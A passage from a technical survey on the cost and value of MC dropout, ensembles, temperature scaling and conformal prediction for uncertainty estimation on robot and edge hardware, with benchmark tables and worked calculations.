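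Microcontrollers have far less memory. In *SNAP-UQ*, Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2025) tested several methods on two of them, mainly for comparison with their own single-pass method. The larger chip had a few megabytes of flash memory for the program and several hundred kilobytes of working memory. A plain network that classifies small photographs took 95 milliseconds and used 3.7 millijoules on it. The smaller chip had less than a megabyte of flash and only tens of kilobytes of working memory, and the same task took 260 milliseconds and 9.5 millijoules with a plain network. For this task, they also tried a deep ensemble and an early-exit ensemble, which adds extra outputs partway through a single network, but neither fitted on the smaller chip.

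The ensemble timings in that paper look too low. On the larger chip, the deep ensemble took 125 milliseconds for photographs and 70 for spoken words, only 32% and 17% longer than one network. Yet the paper describes ensembles of three or five networks, with computation growing in proportion to their number, so even three should take about 285 and 180 milliseconds. Perhaps the ensembles used smaller networks, but without an explanation, the timings are not good evidence against linear growth.

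Lamaakal and colleagues left MC dropout off the smaller chip because its latency and energy grow roughly linearly with the number of passes. The extra passes would have needed little more memory, since they reuse the same weights and a classifier only has to keep running totals of its outputs. Ten passes of the photograph network would take 2.6 seconds and 95 millijoules. A battery could supply that energy, which is about half what the Orin uses for one pass of the larger depth network. The delay would usually be too long for a moving robot, though a robot that checks a slow process every minute could wait.

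### When samples can run as a batch

The measurements so far mostly support the premise that T passes take about T times as long as one. The ensembles on the Orin took 10.3 times as long as a single network. But a GPU can also process several samples in one batch, which sometimes takes much less time than running them one after another.

Whether it does depends on what limits the chip. A processor has to fetch numbers from memory and multiply them, and it can do both at once, so the slower of the two sets the pace:

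time ≈ the larger of (operations ÷ operations per second) and (bytes moved ÷ bytes per second)

If the chip fetches weights more slowly than it multiplies, its multipliers are idle part of the time. Batching can reduce this idle time because the chip fetches each weight once and uses it for every sample. MC dropout can benefit because its passes share weights, but a deep ensemble benefits much less.

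The saving from batching also depends on the kind of layer. A fully connected layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so ten separate passes move about 10.02 million numbers, while a batch of ten moves 1.02 million. The convolutional layer from the previous section has only 9,216 weights, but on its grid of 112 × 112 positions it reads 401,408 values and writes as many again for each sample. Ten separate passes therefore move 8.12 million numbers and a batch of ten moves 8.04 million, a saving of 1%. Later layers of an image network have more weights and work on smaller grids, so batching helps them more.

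Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating VLA Inference with Perturbation Informed Execution*, measured this effect on networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. These networks start from random noise, and different noise gives a different movement, so the robot can generate several candidates and compare them. The AGX Orin's multipliers become the limit at about 208 operations per byte fetched. In one of these networks, π0.5, the part that generates movements does 59 operations per byte with one sample, 206 with six and 240 with eight. The multipliers therefore have spare capacity up to about six samples, which Lee and colleagues set as their limit for the Orin.

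On the Orin, π0.5 took 310 milliseconds for one sample, 362 for five, 464 for ten and 677 for twenty. Ten samples took only 1.5 times as long as one. Ordinary MC dropout would save less time, because part of π0.5's saving comes from processing the image and the instruction once for all the samples, rather than from batching. Lee and colleagues ran the Orin in its maximum-power mode, whereas Sudhakar and colleagues used its 30-watt mode.

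Wickramasuriya, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware- and Vision-in-the-Loop Validation of Deep Monocular Pose Estimation*, ran copies of a whole network side by side on a drone. The drone carries a Jetson Orin NX, a smaller module, and estimates its position relative to a ship from camera images. One copy produced 5.5 estimates per second with a delay of 0.18 seconds. Two copies working on successive images produced 9.0 per second with only slightly more delay, 0.22 seconds. Gains after that were small. Four copies produced 11.1 per second with a delay of 0.36 seconds, and nearly exhausted the GPU's memory and computing capacity.

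If those four copies had been members of an ensemble processing the same image, they would have taken roughly twice as long as one network instead of four times as long. The flight controller, which must run on the same module in flight, would have reduced that gain. With it running, the delay rose to 0.21 seconds for one copy and 0.40 seconds for four.

| Device | What ran | One | Several | Ratio |
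|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGX Orin, 30 W | Depth network, ensemble of 10 | 27 ms | 279 ms | 10.3 |
| AGX Orin, 30 W | FastDepth, ensemble of 10 | 12 ms | 124 ms | 10.3 |
| Orin NX | Ship-position network, 4 copies side by side | 180 ms | 360 ms | 2.0 |
| AGX Orin, maximum power | π0.5, 10 samples in a batch | 310 ms | 464 ms | 1.5 |
| AGX Thor, maximum power | π0.5, 10 samples in a batch | 127 ms | 179 ms | 1.4 |

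The Thor is newer and faster than the Orin. *Moving Target Defense for Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (2019) reported that on an older module, the Jetson AGX Xavier, running up to 20 small networks in parallel saved little time over running them one at a time, because the networks used up the GPU's capacity.

Linear growth is therefore a good estimate when one pass already keeps the chip busy, as on the 130-gram car, but it is too high for a large module running a network that leaves its multipliers idle.

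### Why dropout disappears when engineers compile a network

Before putting a trained network on a robot, engineers usually convert it with a compiler such as NVIDIA's TensorRT, which merges layers, stores numbers with fewer bits and picks the fastest routine for each step. Because dropout does nothing in ordinary prediction, the compiler or the export tool that runs before it usually deletes the dropout layers. Thirty passes of the same input through the compiled network then give identical outputs, with a variance of zero. This triggers no error, and the robot treats the zero variance as complete certainty.

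One workaround is to give the network the dropout mask as an extra input and multiply a layer's values by it. The compiler cannot delete this multiplication because the mask's values aren't set until the robot is running. But the computer has to generate new masks and send them to the chip for every pass, and the extra multiplication may prevent the compiler from merging the layers on either side of it.

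Storing values in 8 bits can also distort the spread of predictions across passes. The conversion software sets the range the 8 bits cover by running the network on sample images, normally with dropout off. With dropout on at a rate of 0.5, the surviving values are twice as large, so some fall outside that range and the chip clips them. Engineers can avoid this by leaving dropout on while the software sets the range.

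Small chips support fewer operations, so the workarounds may not be available. *TCUQ* (2025), another comparison on microcontrollers, leaves out MC dropout because the method relies on a specialised dropout module that is impractical on these chips. Other Bayesian methods have similar problems. In *Accelerated Execution of Bayesian Neural Networks using a Single Probabilistic Forward Pass*, Klein, Selker and colleagues (2025) needed operations that standard deep learning libraries lack, so they wrote them for the open-source compiler TVM.

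Running a network without its compiled GPU version can add more time than the extra passes do. *Architecture Dependent Temporal Observability Under Deployment Interference in Edge Inference Systems* (Swami and Chougule, 2026) reports two latencies for the image classifier MobileNetV2 on a Jetson Orin Nano: 1.23 milliseconds when compiled with TensorRT for the GPU, and 171 milliseconds in a general-purpose program on the main processor. Most of that difference probably comes from the processor rather than the compiler. But more than a hundred compiled passes would fit in the time of one pass on the main processor, so a designer should check which version a published latency refers to before multiplying it by T.

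### The slowest frame

A robot that must brake before it reaches an obstacle needs every frame processed in time, and average latency does not show whether that will happen. In *FALCON*, Que, Liu and Yao (2026) ran ResNet-50 on 100,000 frames on each of several devices. On a Jetson Orin NX, the slowest frame took between 1.1 and 4.4 times as long as the median, depending on the power mode and the run. They used the same image every time, so the variation came from the device. They attribute such delays on GPUs to scheduling changes, operating system interruptions, overheating and competition between programs. On the KR260, an FPGA board, the slowest frame stayed within 1.5 times the median.

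If the depth network that takes 27 milliseconds varied as much as ResNet-50 did in the worst of those runs, a single pass could take 119 milliseconds. A robot with a deadline of 100 milliseconds could then miss it with just one pass, even though three passes would fit at the median time.

The effect on ten passes depends on how long a slowdown lasts. If only one pass is slow, the total rises from 279 to about 370 milliseconds. If all ten are slow, because the chip has overheated or another program keeps competing for it, the total is 1.2 seconds, in which a robot moving at 10 metres per second travels 12 metres.

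Swami and Chougule observed both isolated spikes and sustained slowdowns on the Orin Nano. When they ran a second program that used a moderate amount of memory, the compiled network's mean latency rose only from 1.23 to 1.47 milliseconds, but the slowest of 2,000 passes took 6.79 milliseconds. Sixteen of the 20 runs were steady, and isolated spikes accounted for the wide variation in the other four. On the main processor, where latency normally varied between about 80 and 250 milliseconds, one of five runs stayed near 198 milliseconds throughout. More samples would partly average out isolated spikes, but not a slowdown that lasts for the whole run.

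The deadline usually applies to more than the network. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) notes that in self-driving software, the time limits that matter for safety often cover the whole chain of processing, and that some steps take longer when more objects are in view. MC dropout on an ordinary image network does the same number of multiplications whatever is in the image, so its running time is easier to plan for, but it has to share the available time with steps whose running times vary.

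When MC dropout runs its passes one after another, the robot can stop at the deadline and use the passes it has finished. Stopping after six passes instead of ten raises the relative error of the variance from 47% to 63%, by the formula in the previous section, but the robot still has an estimate. Stopping early isn't possible within a single batch, because all of its samples finish together. A robot with a strict deadline may therefore do better with several small batches, even if one large batch would be faster on average.

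If not even one pass finishes in time, the robot needs another fallback. Que and colleagues use a timer that publishes the previous result, shifted to allow for the vehicle's movement and marked as out of date. In 300,000 test frames with a deadline of 100 milliseconds, an output always arrived no more than 10.2 milliseconds after the deadline. These tests used six passes of ResNet-50 per frame as a stand-in, because their full system still takes about 1.3 seconds per frame. The fallback cannot show a pedestrian who first appears in the missed frame, so the planner has to treat the "out of date" mark itself as a warning.

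## How much the extra passes improve the estimates

A variance calculated from ten passes has a relative error of 47%, and using fifty passes reduces the error to 20%. This suggests that good estimates need many samples, the third premise of the case against sampling. But a robot uses the variance only to decide how far to trust a prediction, and a rough estimate may be enough for that. Researchers test this on images with known answers, comparing sampled predictions with those of a single pass, and many passes with few.

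### The 2019 benchmark

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran a large comparison that researchers still cite when they call deep ensembles the gold standard. They trained image classifiers on ImageNet and distorted the test photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring them, at five strengths each. The table gives the median scores over all the distorted test sets, and the 75th-percentile ECE.

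| Method | Passes per image | Median ECE | ECE exceeded by the worst quarter | Median NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 1 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 2.91 |
| Plain network with temperature scaling | 1 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 2.84 |
| MC dropout | 128 | 0.043 | 0.109 | 3.05 |
| Deep ensemble | 10 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 2.45 |

On ImageNet, MC dropout more than halved the plain network's median ECE, but its NLL was slightly worse. Lower accuracy could explain this, since it also raises the NLL. Ovadia and colleagues had not tuned the methods' settings on ImageNet. They did tune the dropout rate on CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller photographs, and there MC dropout improved both scores, lowering the median ECE from 0.127 to 0.034 and the median NLL from 1.12 to 0.77.

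Sampling takes very little computation when dropout is applied only before the last layer, but this method's median expected calibration error (ECE) on CIFAR-10 was 0.136, slightly worse than the plain network's. Gaussian variational networks did best on distorted handwritten digits but were hard to train on anything larger. On an ad-click dataset, their median ECE was 0.254, compared with 0.097 for the plain network.

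The benchmark used 128 passes per image, far more than a robot could manage, but most of them made little difference. Ovadia and colleagues also tried smaller numbers on blurred CIFAR-10 images, measuring the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities. The gains diminished beyond five passes for MC dropout and variational networks, and beyond five networks for ensembles.

### Segmentation in clear weather, rain and fog

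MC dropout has done less well on newer networks, which start from large models already trained on enormous image collections. *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation* (Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich, 2026) tested several methods on a network that labels every pixel of a street scene as road, pedestrian, building and so on. The network's backbone, the large early part that extracts features from the image, is the smallest version of the pretrained model SAM2. The head, the smaller last part, turns those features into labels.

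The network was trained on Cityscapes, a set of photographs taken in cities in Germany and neighbouring countries, and tested on Cityscapes images with and without artificial rain and fog. The study compared MC dropout with ten passes, ten separately initialised heads on one shared backbone, and test-time augmentation, which runs the plain network on flipped and rescaled copies of the image. The times were measured on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre processor much faster than anything a small robot carries.

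| Method | Time | ECE, clear | ECE, rain | ECE, fog | Errors flagged: clear, rain, fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 59 ms | 0.95% | 5.09% | 3.09% | 76%, 81%, 80% |
| MC dropout, 10 passes | 656 ms | 1.30% | 5.33% | 5.67% | 80%, 78%, 81% |
| Ten heads, shared backbone | 315 ms | 0.65% | 7.07% | 4.82% | 92%, 83%, 89% |
| Test-time augmentation | 203 ms | 1.76% | 0.84% | 7.46% | 81%, 84%, 77% |

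MC dropout took eleven times as long as the plain network and had a higher ECE in all three conditions. The ten heads were best calibrated in clear weather but worst in rain. Test-time augmentation was best in rain and worst in fog. Averaging over altered copies usually lowers confidence, and in rain the reduction may have matched the loss of accuracy by coincidence. An evidential network, which estimates its uncertainty in a single pass, had the highest ECE in every condition.

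The last column shows how many of the wrongly labelled pixels had an uncertainty above the image's median. A score unrelated to the errors would flag about half of them. The ten heads flagged the most in both clear weather and fog, so they ranked pixels well even where their confidence was wrong. But half the pixels count as uncertain whatever the weather, because the threshold is each image's own median. The test can therefore show which parts of a foggy image to distrust, but not whether the uncertainty would warn a robot about the whole image.

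Landgraf and colleagues used what was in some ways a weak version of MC dropout. The only dropout layer they describe is in the head, just before the final projection to labels. As with the depth networks on the Jetson Orin, the spread of the predictions therefore doesn't reflect uncertainty about the features, and most of the 656 milliseconds probably went to repeating identical computations.

Sampling looked better on indoor photographs, where the plain network's ECE was 16.8%. MC dropout reduced it to 13.2% and the ten heads to 11.2%. But both made the labels less accurate. The average overlap between predicted and true regions fell from 43.6% to 38.2% with dropout and 39.1% with the ten heads.

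### Object detectors and stochastic depth

Müller and colleagues compared MC dropout with stochastic depth, which drops whole blocks of layers, on three networks that find and name objects in photographs. Stochastic depth began as a training technique, and other researchers had already used it to estimate uncertainty in segmentation. To score how well the uncertainty estimates ranked detections, Müller and colleagues had each detector reject its most uncertain detections first and averaged the accuracy of those that remained.

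| Detector | ECE: dropout, stochastic depth | Ranking score: dropout, stochastic depth |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.213, 0.247 | 0.680, 0.741 |
| YOLOv8x | 0.060, 0.035 | 0.668, 0.778 |
| RT-DETRx | 0.088, 0.073 | 0.726, 0.784 |

Stochastic depth ranked detections better than dropout on all three detectors and had the lower ECE on two, though dropout found objects slightly more accurately. The comparison isn't quite even, because the table shows each method at its best overall setting. On Faster R-CNN and YOLOv8x, those settings use different confidence cut-offs for discarding detections, and Müller and colleagues found that the cut-off affected the results more than anything else. Only the RT-DETRx results use the same settings for both methods. Müller and colleagues also did not report the plain detectors' uncertainty scores, so the results do not show whether either kind of sampling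 beat a single pass.

The detectors were then tested on unfamiliar images, including bad weather, cartoons and tattoos. On tattoos, RT-DETRx with MC dropout lost about 70% of the detection accuracy it had on ordinary photographs, while its average entropy rose by a third. YOLOv8x lost a similar share of its accuracy, but its entropy rose by only 22%. The entropy of Faster R-CNN, which was less accurate to begin with, nearly doubled. Stochastic depth gave similar results to dropout. For the two more accurate detectors, the rise in uncertainty was small enough that a robot would need a finely set threshold to detect it.

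### Five passes or fifty

Varying the number of passes, T, from 5 to 20 had only a minor effect on Müller and colleagues' detectors. Several other teams have reported scores for different numbers of passes, and most also found little change.

*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) reports how well MC dropout separates wrong predictions from right ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. *Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation* (2026) tests a variational network on 23 unfamiliar datasets. *CheXmask-U* (2025) locates anatomical landmarks on chest X-rays and measures how strongly the uncertainty correlates with the error.

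| Source and score | Fewest passes | More | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, ECE | 0.045 (T = 5) | 0.042 (10) | 0.044 (30) |
| *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, error detection | 0.811 (5) | 0.836 (10) | 0.838 (30) |
| *Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation*, ECE | 0.115 (1) | 0.116 (5) | 0.119 (50) |
| *CheXmask-U*, correlation with error | 0.52 (10) | 0.54 (25) | 0.59 (50) |

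In *Conditional Uncertainty-Aware Political Deepfake Detection with Stochastic Convolutional Neural Networks* (2026), the ECE of one of the two networks even increased with T between 1 and 50. The X-ray network is the clearest exception in the table. It improved with 50 passes, which took more than four times as long as ten, but did not improve further with 200. Another exception is Qendro and colleagues' activity-recognition network, whose NLL fell steeply between three passes and ten. With only three passes, there is a greater chance that they all give the correct answer a very low probability, which NLL penalises heavily.

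This early levelling off seems to conflict with the large sampling error at ten passes. The explanation is that a score for a whole test set depends on how large the sampling error is compared with the differences between images. Suppose that the true variances of about two-thirds of a robot's images lie within a factor of four of the typical one. If their logarithms are roughly Gaussian, they have a standard deviation of ln 4, or 1.39. Sampling with ten passes adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.50 to each logarithm, so the correlation between the estimated and the true logarithms is

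1.39 / √(1.39² + 0.50²) = 0.94

The next table shows the results of the same calculation for other values of T and for images that are more alike, assuming the outputs of the passes are roughly Gaussian.

| T | Noise in the logarithm | Correlation, typical factor of four | Correlation, typical factor of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.22 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
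| 20 | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

For a robot that meets varied scenes, five or ten passes therefore give most of the ranking that dropout can provide. A robot that inspects identical parts on a conveyor belt benefits more from additional passes, because its images differ less. Chest X-rays also look much alike, which may be why that network needed 50 passes.

These correlations compare the estimates with the exact variance under dropout, not with the network's errors. In the X-ray results, the correlation with the error levelled off at about 0.59, and more passes did not raise it. The remaining mismatch comes from the dropout distribution itself and from the randomness of individual errors.

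### Whether better settings would rescue dropout

The distribution that dropout samples from can be a very poor measure of uncertainty. Djupskås and colleagues found that the spread of dropout's predictions stayed nearly flat where training data were missing, and more passes would only have measured that spread more precisely. Defenders of dropout can reply that researchers often choose a poor dropout rate or put dropout in the wrong layers.

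The placement of dropout affects the quality of the uncertainty estimates. When Müller and colleagues put dropout in a single layer of RT-DETRx, the average ECE was 0.073 for the earliest position and 0.042 for the latest. In YOLOv8x, the earliest layer gave the better ECE and the latest gave the better ranking, so the best placement depends on the network and on whether calibration or ranking matters more. *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation in Semantic Segmentation via Monte-Carlo Frequency Dropout* (2025) reports that the best dropout rate also depends on placement. For liver tumours, high rates worked better in the encoder, which extracts features, and low rates worked better in the decoder.

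The best dropout rate also differed between models and datasets when *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) tuned it for five language models on three sets of mathematics questions. Four of the five models needed a higher rate on the hardest set. By contrast, *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation for ACORN, a geometric deep learning tracking pipeline* (2025) found that any rate below 30% gave uncertainties of similar size in a particle-physics network trained at 10%. It changed the rate only at prediction time.

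Designers can't tune the dropout rate on its own. *A Cubing Strategy for Identifying Stable Hyperparameter Regions for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) points out that Gal and Ghahramani's formula ties the rate to the weight decay. Raising the rate from 0.1 to 0.5 without changing the weight decay either changes the prior or raises the assumed noise variance by 80%. A network also has to train with dropout for long enough. After brief fine-tuning, Müller and colleagues' detectors tolerated drop rates of only about 1%.

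*Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) provides the most direct evidence that tuning helps. Asgharnezhad, Shamsi and colleagues used three automatic search methods to choose the dropout rates and layer sizes of small classifiers, on medical data, pictures of cats and dogs, and artificial data points. Tuning lowered the ECE in 29 of 30 comparisons with ordinary MC dropout. With ResNet-50 features of heart scans, for example, the ECE fell from 1.97% to between 0.80% and 1.16%.

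It's hard to tell how much of this came from the dropout rate. The searches also changed the layer sizes and used a new loss function, and they produced very different rates for the same task. On the heart scans with another feature extractor, for example, the three searches set the first dropout rate to 0.22, 0.40 and 0.50. The stated purpose of the loss function is to make wrong predictions uncertain, but as published it penalises entropy on every prediction, including wrong ones. All the tests used data of the same kind as the training set, so they do not address the failure that Djupskås and colleagues found.

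Tuning may not fix that failure. In the four-unit layer described earlier, the variance is proportional to r/(1 − r), so raising the dropout rate from 0.2 to 0.5 makes it four times larger for every image. That can improve the calibration, but it doesn't specifically raise the uncertainty on unfamiliar images. In a deep network, the effect is less uniform because changing the rate also changes the learned weights. But the spread was still flat after Djupskås and colleagues tuned their settings with an automatic search. Pooling several networks with different random starts helped more, and the pooled uncertainty matched the Bayesian methods more closely when they trained those networks without dropout.

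*Rate-In* (2024) is more flexible because it sets the dropout rate separately for each layer and input image, based on an estimate of how much information the dropout destroys. This could in principle change which images get a wide spread of predictions, but the robot has to do extra calculations for each image, whereas ordinary tuning happens before deployment.

### Temperature scaling

If a robot only needs its confidence to match its accuracy, temperature scaling may achieve that with one pass. The network in the earlier example judged 20 images of the path ahead, and got seven of ten right at a confidence of 0.9 and six of ten right at 0.6. With two classes, a confidence c corresponds to a gap of ln(c / (1 − c)) between the raw scores, so the gaps are 2.20 and 0.41.

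The fitting program finds the temperature that minimizes the NLL, and for these images that temperature is 2.44. Dividing the gaps by 2.44 gives 0.90 and 0.17, or confidences of 0.71 and 0.54. The ECE falls from 0.10 to 0.035 and the NLL from 0.72 to 0.65. Some error remains because a single temperature cannot reduce confidence in the overconfident answers without also reducing it in the others, which were already calibrated.

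Temperature scaling requires one division per raw score at run time. Engineers can avoid this by dividing the last layer's weights by the temperature in advance. A depth network can be corrected similarly by multiplying every predicted variance by one factor. The factor that gives the lowest NLL is the average of (error)² / (predicted variance) over the held-out images.

Temperature scaling never changes which class has the highest score, so accuracy stays the same. With two classes, it cannot change the order of images by confidence either, and with more classes it usually changes the order only slightly. So it does little to help a robot pick out the images it is most likely to misclassify.

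Temperature scaling also assumes that the held-out images resemble those the robot will see. In Ovadia and colleagues' ImageNet results, it still helped under distortion, though less than sampling did. On the advertisement data, it worsened the median NLL under shift from 0.79 to 0.83.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) shows that temperature scaling can worsen calibration on heavily distorted photographs. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, it cut the ECE of ConvNeXt, a recent network, from 0.094 to 0.016. But on photographs distorted at the highest strength, it raised the ECE of EVA, another recent network, by 0.034. These networks are underconfident on ordinary photographs. Distortion lowers their accuracy more than their confidence, so the initial underconfidence partly cancels the overconfidence that distortion causes. Temperature scaling removes that initial underconfidence.

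ResNet-50 was overconfident from the start, and temperature scaling still helped it on two sets of unfamiliar photographs. A designer therefore needs to know whether a network is overconfident or underconfident before correcting it. The margin may also disappear when designers adapt a large network to a small dataset, as they often do for robots. When Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned the recent networks on images of skin lesions, distortion again made the calibration worse.

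Temperature scaling and ensembles can both fail under severe shift. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, added artificial cloud to satellite images and found that neither method prevented the loss of calibration. Under the thickest cloud, average accuracy was only 15%, yet the networks were so confident that a rule for rejecting uncertain predictions would have rejected almost none. The result is weaker evidence about full deep ensembles, because Lehmann and colleagues kept the backbone fixed and trained only small classifiers on its features. If cloud makes those shared features misleading, all the classifiers can be confidently wrong.

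### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction also uses held-out images, but it produces a range that should contain the true value with a chosen probability. For a depth network, an engineer sets aside n labelled images that played no part in training and takes one measurement from each. The score for each measurement is the size of the error divided by the predicted standard deviation. If α is the acceptable share of misses, the engineer sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call this score k. For a new image, the range is

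predicted depth ± k × predicted standard deviation

With 99 images and α = 0.1, k is the 90th smallest score. If k is 2.5 and the network predicts 3 metres with a standard deviation of 0.2, the range runs from 2.5 to 3.5 metres. The guarantee holds if the new image is of the same kind as the other 99, because its score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90.

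This works for any network and any shape of error, and at run time it adds one multiplication and two additions per prediction. The standard deviation can come from a single pass or from sampling. The guarantee holds even if the standard deviation is poor, but some ranges will then be wider than necessary or too narrow.

The guarantee holds only on average. A robot's predicted ranges could contain the true depth for 98% of easy images, which make up five-sixths of the total, and for only 50% of hard ones, and still reach 90% overall. The guarantee also requires exchangeability, meaning that the old and new images could be swapped without changing the probabilities. Successive camera frames look alike, so an engineer learns much less from 99 frames of one drive than from 99 images of separate places. The same is true of neighbouring pixels within an image.

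Fog violates the assumption more seriously. If the errors are Gaussian and fog doubles them while the predicted standard deviation stays the same, a range designed to contain the true depth 90% of the time would contain it only 59% of the time, and the robot could not detect this from the calculation.

Engineers can correct for some shifts by giving certain held-out images more weight. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) states two conditions for this reweighting. The relation between input and correct answer must stay the same while the mix of inputs changes, and the original data must cover the inputs met in use. If a robot moves from mostly bright rooms to mostly dim ones, engineers could give the dim held-out images more weight. They could not correct for fog this way if none of the held-out images showed it.

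*Uncertainty-Aware Online Extrinsic Calibration* (2025) combines conformal prediction with MC dropout to estimate the position and angle of a vehicle's sensors relative to one another. More passes gave better ranges for these estimates, but the improvement slowed after 25 passes, the number chosen.

### What each added pass gives the robot

On the Jetson Orin, each extra pass of the larger depth network takes about 25 milliseconds. If dropout's variance typically differs by a factor of four between the robot's images, going from five passes to ten takes another 125 milliseconds and raises the correlation between the estimated and exact variance from 0.87 to 0.94. Going from ten to fifty takes another second and raises the correlation to 0.99. A robot moving at 10 metres per second travels 10 metres in that time, so there is little reason to run more than ten passes while it is moving.

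The third premise is therefore mostly wrong about the number of samples. But this is only a limited advantage for MC dropout, because on several of these networks its estimates were no better than those of a single pass, and extra passes cannot fix a spread that fails to widen on unfamiliar inputs. For a robot that stays in familiar surroundings and needs only calibrated confidence, designers should try a single pass with temperature scaling first. If the robot may meet conditions its training data did not cover, five separately trained networks are likely to be a better use of the computation than fifty dropout passes, provided they fit in memory.

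## Sharing work between samples and across camera frames

The fourth premise of the case against sampling is that samples cannot share work, so each one needs a full forward pass. This holds only if the randomness starts at the first layer. If dropout acts only in the head, the backbone produces the same features on every pass, so the computer can run it once, store the features and run only the head T times. If the backbone accounts for a share b of the computation, the cost in full passes is

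cost = b + T(1 − b)

If the backbone does 80% of the work, ten samples take as much computation as 2.8 full passes instead of 10. If it does half of the work, they take as much as 5.5. Sharing the backbone can't reduce computation by more than a factor of 1/(1 − b), where b is the backbone's share of the work, however many samples the robot takes. That limit is five when the share is 80% and two when it is half.

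Successive frames from a moving camera show nearly the same scene, so the computer can also share work by running one pass per frame and comparing the results across frames.

### Random heads on a fixed backbone

Rock, Azevedo and colleagues (2021), in *On Efficient Uncertainty Estimation for Resource-Constrained Mobile Applications*, timed the first approach on the main processor of a Jetson Nano. Their network marks which pixels of a photograph belong to a person, and only its later layers use dropout. In their method, called branched MC dropout, the computer stores the output of the earlier layers and runs the later layers once per sample, as a batch. The table compares three dropout samples with an ensemble of three networks. The Dice score measures the overlap between the predicted and true outlines, with 1 being a perfect match.

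| Method | Time | Dice score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.9 s | 0.791 | 0.035 |
| Deep ensemble | 2.7 s | 0.889 | 0.007 |
| MC dropout, full passes | 2.8 s | 0.855 | 0.013 |
| Branched MC dropout | 1.4 s | 0.855 | 0.013 |

Storing the features halved the time. The results didn't change, because both versions of MC dropout perform the same calculation. Each extra sample took about 0.25 seconds, so ten samples would take a little over 3 seconds instead of 9. With three samples, MC dropout's expected calibration error was nearly two-thirds lower than the plain network's, though temperature scaling might have achieved part of that reduction with one pass.

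Rock and colleagues also dropped whole channels, the separate feature maps inside a convolutional layer, so the processor could skip computing them instead of multiplying the results by zero. In preliminary tests with a dropout rate of 75%, this made the computation up to 3.8 times faster.

They also used a higher dropout rate at run time than in training, which makes the samples differ more. On distorted CIFAR-10 images, a network trained with 10% dropout and run with 30% matched or beat a deep ensemble of three networks. But its layers were three times as wide as the ensemble's. Tripling a layer's input and output channels requires about nine times as many multiplications, so this result does not show that dropout needed less computation than the ensemble.

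Larger savings require the random part of the network to be very small. *Efficient Monte-Carlo Dropout for Uncertainty Quantification* (Srinivasan, 2025) splits the network in two and reports a preliminary speedup of 25 to 33 times. If the whole speedup came from running the first, non-random part only once, the random part could account for at most 4% of the computation.

Sudhakar and colleagues apparently missed this saving when they ran their depth network on the Jetson AGX Orin. They applied dropout only in the decoder, but the energy use suggests that they reran the encoder for each of the ten passes. If they had run it only once, the decoder would have to use nearly all of the network's energy, which is unlikely when the encoder has 50 layers.

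One full pass takes about 206 millijoules. If the encoder used half of that, storing and reusing its output would have cut the added energy from 1,854 to about 930 millijoules. If it used 80%, the added energy would have fallen to about 370 millijoules and the total time from roughly 280 milliseconds to 76. Even then, dropout would have added 37 times as much energy as the network's own variance output, with no clear improvement in the estimates.

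Storing the features also takes memory. Many depth networks pass features from several encoder stages to the decoder, and all of them must stay in memory until the last sample is finished. If the network runs as one compiled program, as it usually does on an accelerator, an engineer must split it into two programs.

The more serious drawback is that the samples are less diverse, because they all share the same errors in the features. Ovadia and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this concern, since dropout only before the last layer gave a slightly worse ECE than no dropout.

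### Ensembles that share most of their weights

A sub-ensemble has several separately trained heads on one backbone. Landgraf and colleagues tested one with ten heads on street scenes. It took 315 milliseconds, compared with 59 for the plain network, so each extra head took about 28 milliseconds, nearly half as long as a full pass. With heads that large, b is only about 0.5.

A sub-ensemble may save less memory than time, because the early layers of an image classifier often account for much of the computation while the later ones hold most of the weights. In *Tiny Deep Ensemble*, Ahmed, Hefenbrock and Tahoori (2024) estimate that the layers duplicated for each head would contain about 75% of the parameters in ResNet-32, a small classifier. Five heads would then need about as much memory as four complete networks.

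Smaller heads save memory, but they may not differ enough to be useful. In the Hydra method, each small head learns to imitate one member of an existing deep ensemble. *TCUQ* reports an NLL of 0.63 for Hydra on CIFAR-10, worse than the plain network's 0.52 and the deep ensemble's 0.37. The paper's explanation is that Hydra needs larger heads than a microcontroller can hold.

An early-exit ensemble adds outputs partway through one network and averages them with the final output. All the exits share a single pass, and some FPGA designs use the same idea. The exits' predictions differ because they use features from different depths, but a fault in the earliest features affects them all. In the *TCUQ* comparison, the early-exit ensemble lowered the NLL on CIFAR-10 from 0.52 to 0.45. On a harder set of photographs with 200 classes, it lowered the NLL from 5.3 to 2.5, better than the deep ensemble's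 3.4. The plain network was very overconfident on the harder set, with an ECE of 0.42, so temperature scaling might have removed much of the difference.

The extra outputs increased the time per image on the larger microcontroller from 58 to 84 milliseconds and the program size from 344 to 541 kilobytes. Replacing them with lighter ones raised the NLL on CIFAR-10 from 0.45 to 0.64, which was worse than with no ensemble.

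BatchEnsemble shares weights throughout the network. Each layer has one weight matrix W, and each member i has two short vectors, s_i for the layer's inputs and r_i for its outputs. For an input x, the member calculates

output = r_i ∘ (W(s_i ∘ x))

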